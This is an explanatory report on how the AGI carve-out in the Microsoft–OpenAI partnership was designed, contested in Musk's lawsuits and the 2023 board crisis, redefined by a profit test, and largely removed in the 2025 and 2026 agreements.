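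The phrase "other commercial terms" also makes the carve-out's financial effect uncertain. If Microsoft received a share of OpenAI's revenue, OpenAI could argue that sales of C did not count. Willison quotes the companies' April 2026 agreement that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", a phrase they probably included because reaching AGI could have affected the payments before. If the exclusive cloud agreement also counted as a commercial term, OpenAI could move C to Amazon's or Google's servers. If it did not, Microsoft would be paid to host C even though it could not sell it. Since Hood expected Azure to bring in far more than the investment itself, Microsoft might then have lost less from the carve-out than the word "excluded" suggests.

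### Microsoft's veto

Microsoft gave up its claim to AGI but gained the power to block major decisions at OpenAI. GeekWire found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that lists the "Major Decisions" investors had to approve, including changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Each decision needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed more than half of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so OpenAI could not make any of these decisions without its consent.

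If $1 billion was 85% of the total, everyone else had put in about $176 million. They would have had to add more than $820 million to outvote Microsoft, even if it added nothing more. If Microsoft had used its option on a second billion while the others added nothing, its share would have risen to about 92%.

Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake in the company. This can be true even though Microsoft supplied most of the money, because not every stake was bought with money. Employees also held stakes, and the nonprofit had received its own in return for the assets it contributed, as Lopatto and Field reported from the trial.

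The major decisions that GeekWire names do not include an AGI determination, so Microsoft probably could not have blocked one directly. But after its investment, Microsoft could have vetoed a merger that followed the determination, and OpenAI had been willing to merge with a rival to keep the Charter's pledge of assistance. As far as the list shows, OpenAI could still have stopped its own work and sent its researchers to help the rival without Microsoft's approval.

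The veto could also have helped Microsoft bargain for access to model C. It came from the partnership agreement, not the technology licence, so it would probably have survived an AGI determination. If the board declared C to be AGI and then wanted to reorganise the company, for example to raise more money or to hand C over to a public body, Microsoft could refuse its consent until OpenAI offered it access to C. The carve-out would remain formally intact, but OpenAI would have to choose between enforcing it and reorganising. In 2025, OpenAI did need Microsoft's consent to restructure.

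Microsoft's position on the nonprofit's board was weaker. Brockman said in 2019 that Microsoft was entitled to a seat but had not taken it. Years later Michael Wetter, an executive in Microsoft's corporate development team, testified that the company had "zero voting rights". Both statements can be true if Microsoft never used its right to a seat, or if the right lapsed. Nadella said publicly in 2023 that Microsoft did not want a board seat. Musk's complaint pointed to a different connection through Reid Hoffman, who had been on Microsoft's board since 2017 and was also on OpenAI's until 2023, according to the *Musk v Altman* digest.

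Wetter's answer is accurate about the boardroom but misleading about Microsoft's influence, because Wetter also confirmed that Microsoft's approval rights covered the 2025 restructuring. In May 2023, when Musk's lawyer was preparing to inspect OpenAI's documents, Musk wrote that he was worried Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". The 2019 terms did not give Microsoft that control, since it could not choose what OpenAI built, appoint a majority of the directors or use C without permission. But OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's agreement to merge, dissolve, restructure or pay its investors, even after OpenAI's board had declared that AGI had arrived.

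## How the carve-out was tested, rewritten and removed

OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in when AGI was declared. An early declaration would have let OpenAI withhold its best model from Microsoft, or sell it under a new contract at a much higher price. Microsoft would have gained from every month of delay, and from disputing any declaration the board made. The Charter's definition could not settle such a dispute, because a system can be AGI on one fair reading of it and not on another.

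In 2019, OpenAI left the decision about whether it had reached AGI to directors who owed their duties to the mission and would not profit from the result. Even Musk (2024) praised this safeguard in the *Complaint* from his first lawsuit against OpenAI. He wrote that OpenAI had deliberately chosen academics and policy experts, most without a financial stake, so that the board would put humanity before financial success.

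Financial independence guarded against greed but did not make directors impartial. The board governed OpenAI, one of the two parties to the contract, and a director with no money at stake could still read the definition of AGI broadly because they thought AGI would be safer outside Microsoft's control. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's money and servers, which was a reason never to declare AGI. The directors also had to know what OpenAI had built and be able to survive a decision that investors or staff hated, and financial independence could not ensure either.

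### November 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two of its directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, found out from screenshots on social media, according to testimony that GeekWire reviewed. Altman said that the chatbot used existing technology and that the board had been discussing such a product for months, so the launch hardly concealed a breakthrough. Still, directors who could miss that launch would have depended on OpenAI's managers to tell them about AGI.

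On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley made the decision without consulting Microsoft, whose executives heard about it 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Up to that point, the board had acted as independently as OpenAI had promised in 2019.

Then employees began telling Altman that they would resign. Over the weekend Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary to employ him, and Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire him and key members of his team. Microsoft estimated that absorbing the OpenAI team would cost about $25 billion. According to Musk, a lawyer for OpenAI warned Toner that the directors could face claims from investors if the company failed, although they owed investors no such duty.

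By 21 November Altman was discussing the next board with Nadella, Scott and Smith by text message. Nadella rejected one name, and Scott answered a suggestion with "Strong strong no". Smith thought it "too risky" to leave Altman's future to the economist Larry Summers, but Summers joined the board, along with the technology executive Bret Taylor. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to stay. Altman returned as chief executive that night.

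The comparison is limited because the dismissal was not an AGI determination. Musk alleged that a breakthrough in AGI had contributed to it, but he offered little evidence beyond news reports, and the board's stated reason was Altman's lack of candour. Employees might also have reacted differently to a vote on AGI, because many held stakes in OpenAI that could have become more valuable if Microsoft lost its rights.

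Microsoft, though, would have had even more reason to intervene, and could have made the staff the same offer. Nadella said after the dismissal that Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability" to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. If he was right, a board that declared AGI against Microsoft's wishes risked keeping the model while the people who had built it left for Microsoft. The directors kept their legal power to declare AGI, but after November 2023 it was hard to believe they could use it against determined opposition.

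### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Musk filed his complaint in a San Francisco court on 29 February 2024. He asked the court to declare that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He wanted the same ruling on Q*, an unreleased OpenAI system known only from news reports, and on other models in development.

He relied mainly on exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, in the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE, a test for graduate school, and 77% on an exam for advanced sommeliers. He also quoted Microsoft researchers who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

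Musk's argument that GPT-4 was AGI was weak under the Charter's definition, which requires a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. GPT-4 answered questions when someone asked them, which did not make it highly autonomous. Passing the bar exam did not show that it could practise law. Musk wrote that it was superior to humans at "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", but a wide variety of tasks is not necessarily most economically valuable work. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also called GPT-4 an "incomplete" version of AGI, which weakened his argument.

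He also accepted that the licence left the decision to OpenAI's board, so he had to explain why a judge should make it instead. He believed that Altman and Microsoft had handpicked the new directors, who would have "every reason to delay" a finding of AGI. If he was right about the directors, the danger was that OpenAI would never declare AGI, rather than that it would declare it prematurely to escape from Microsoft.

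No court ruled on the claim. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk withdraws lawsuit against OpenAI* (2024). He sued again in federal court that summer. In the count reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024), he asked the court to rule that Microsoft's licence was void or, if it was valid, to declare that GPT-4, its successors GPT-4T and GPT-4o, and OpenAI's next models were AGI.

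The judge put some claims on hold so that others could go to trial quickly. None of the counts she considered in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025) was about whether a model was AGI. The claims she let go forward in January 2026 concerned breach of charitable trust, fraud, unjust enrichment, and Microsoft's alleged help with a breach of duty, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026).

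On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that they did not rule on the merits. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Microsoft was cleared because of the same deadline, Tom's Hardware reported. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, according to PBS. The trial therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and it did not address whether GPT-4 was AGI.

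### The $100 billion test

By the time Musk sued, Microsoft and OpenAI had privately changed the test for AGI. The Information revealed the change in December 2024, in a passage that Willison quotes. Under the companies' 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. That maximum was about $100 billion.

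The profit test changed the definition of AGI, the first part of the 2019 design. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the test as an addition to the older standard of outperforming humans at most valuable work. On that reading, a system would have to meet both standards. One that could do nearly every job might still not count as AGI if competition kept its price so close to its cost that it earned too little.

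Unlike the Charter's definition, the $100 billion threshold names a sum of money, but it is still hard to check because it refers to the "ability" to generate that sum. A model earning $10 billion a year in profit would reach $100 billion if customers kept using it for ten years, but not if a rival displaced it after three. The Decoder noted that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029 and concluded that the threshold could be many years away. That conclusion assumes OpenAI had to earn the money first. If a forecast was enough, OpenAI could have declared AGI much earlier, and the companies would have argued about the forecast.

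The figure is close to Microsoft's $92 billion target, so the new test was roughly whether OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay Microsoft in full. If the test also followed the annual increases in Microsoft's limit, the threshold for AGI would have risen every year from 2025.

The test reduced the conflict of interest. Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay Microsoft everything it was owed, so Microsoft could lose much less from an early declaration. But the companies did so by tying AGI to investors' returns, which the board was originally meant to disregard when judging AGI.

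### The 2025 dispute

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit company into a more conventional one, which required Microsoft's consent. Microsoft withheld its consent because it wanted the AGI clause removed, according to The Decoder's summary of a report by The Information.

Nadella doubted that anyone would reach AGI, while Altman believed that OpenAI was close to being able to declare it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Futurism described. Nadella's doubt is consistent with his fighting over the clause, because Microsoft would lose its rights when OpenAI *declared* AGI, and a sceptic has more reason than a believer to fear a premature declaration.

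In June 2025, Wired described the clause as having three parts. OpenAI's board could declare on its own that it had reached AGI as the Charter defined it, which would cut Microsoft off from that technology. A separate standard, "sufficient AGI", was based on the profit test, and Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had met it. The contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently. If Wired was right, the 2023 profit test did not replace the board's power to declare AGI, which makes Microsoft's alarm easier to understand.

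Wired also reported on an unreleased OpenAI paper that sorted general AI into five levels of capability. The scale would have been useful to researchers, but publishing it could have weakened OpenAI's position with Microsoft. If OpenAI had then declared AGI while its models were still on one of the lower levels, Microsoft could have cited the paper to dispute the claim. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to keep the definition vague, which gave its board more discretion over when to declare AGI.

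Both sides had something to lose from a stalemate, because Microsoft faced a possible declaration of AGI and OpenAI needed money. According to GeekWire, a large financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing its restructuring by the end of the year. The companies signed a memorandum on 11 September and announced their new agreement on 28 October.

### October 2025: Microsoft gains rights to AGI

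The new agreement reversed the central exclusion of 2019. OpenAI (2025) wrote in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that Microsoft's rights to its models and products would run through 2032 and now included "models post-AGI, with appropriate safety guardrails". If OpenAI built a model that could run a law practice for months without help, Microsoft could use it in its office software even after a declaration of AGI.

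The word "now" also casts doubt on a 2024 report in The Information, in which a source said Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If the exclusion had already ended, the companies would have had no need to add post-AGI models in 2025. The source was probably mistaken or was describing terms still under negotiation.

The board was also no longer the sole judge. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to verify the declaration. This was a sensible but partial answer to the incentive problem, since neither company could settle the matter alone. The panel could reject a declaration that came too early, but nothing in the announced terms let it act if OpenAI did not declare AGI, which was Musk's worry. The companies did not announce who would choose the experts.

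A verified declaration would still have had three main effects:

- **Exclusivity.** Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure's exclusive right to offer programming access to its models, lasted until AGI.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel had verified AGI.
- **Research methods.** Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential methods when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

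The revenue share alone gave OpenAI a strong reason to declare AGI early. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a 2026 news report. At its 2025 revenue of more than $20 billion, ending the payments would have saved OpenAI over $4 billion a year.

The terms on research preserved a small part of the carve-out. OpenAI counted "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as research. So if it built AGI and used it only internally, for example to design better models, it could perhaps have kept that system from Microsoft after the panel's decision. But OpenAI also wrote that research did not include model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that Microsoft kept its rights to those. It is hard to see how Microsoft could have a right to a model's weights but not to the model, and the companies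 might well have argued over this.

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to stay within limits on computing power. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

### The remaining triggers, February to April 2026

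On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that day that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They did not state the definition, so the public still could not tell whether the panel would have to apply the Charter's definition, the profit test or both.

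Two months later the companies removed most of the terms that the panel's decision would have affected. Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. It will pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft will no longer pay OpenAI a share of its revenue. Microsoft (2026) posted the same terms.

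AGI therefore no longer affects exclusivity, the revenue share or Microsoft's licence for models. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead, but neither company mentioned research methods in April, so the October rule on them may have survived. If it did, a verified declaration of AGI could still end Microsoft's access to those methods before 2030.

The April terms suit both companies better than a fight over the definition of AGI. OpenAI can sell through Amazon without first proving that it has built AGI, and Microsoft knows that no declaration of AGI can stop OpenAI's large payments to it. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, including its revenue share, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

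*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), published on 28 July, almost certainly describes the April agreement, although Malik wrote that the companies had revised their partnership "again". The article gives the same terms as the April agreement: a non-exclusive licence through 2032, capped payments through 2030 and no more payments from Microsoft to OpenAI. The Yicai article, published ten days later, mentions no revision after April.
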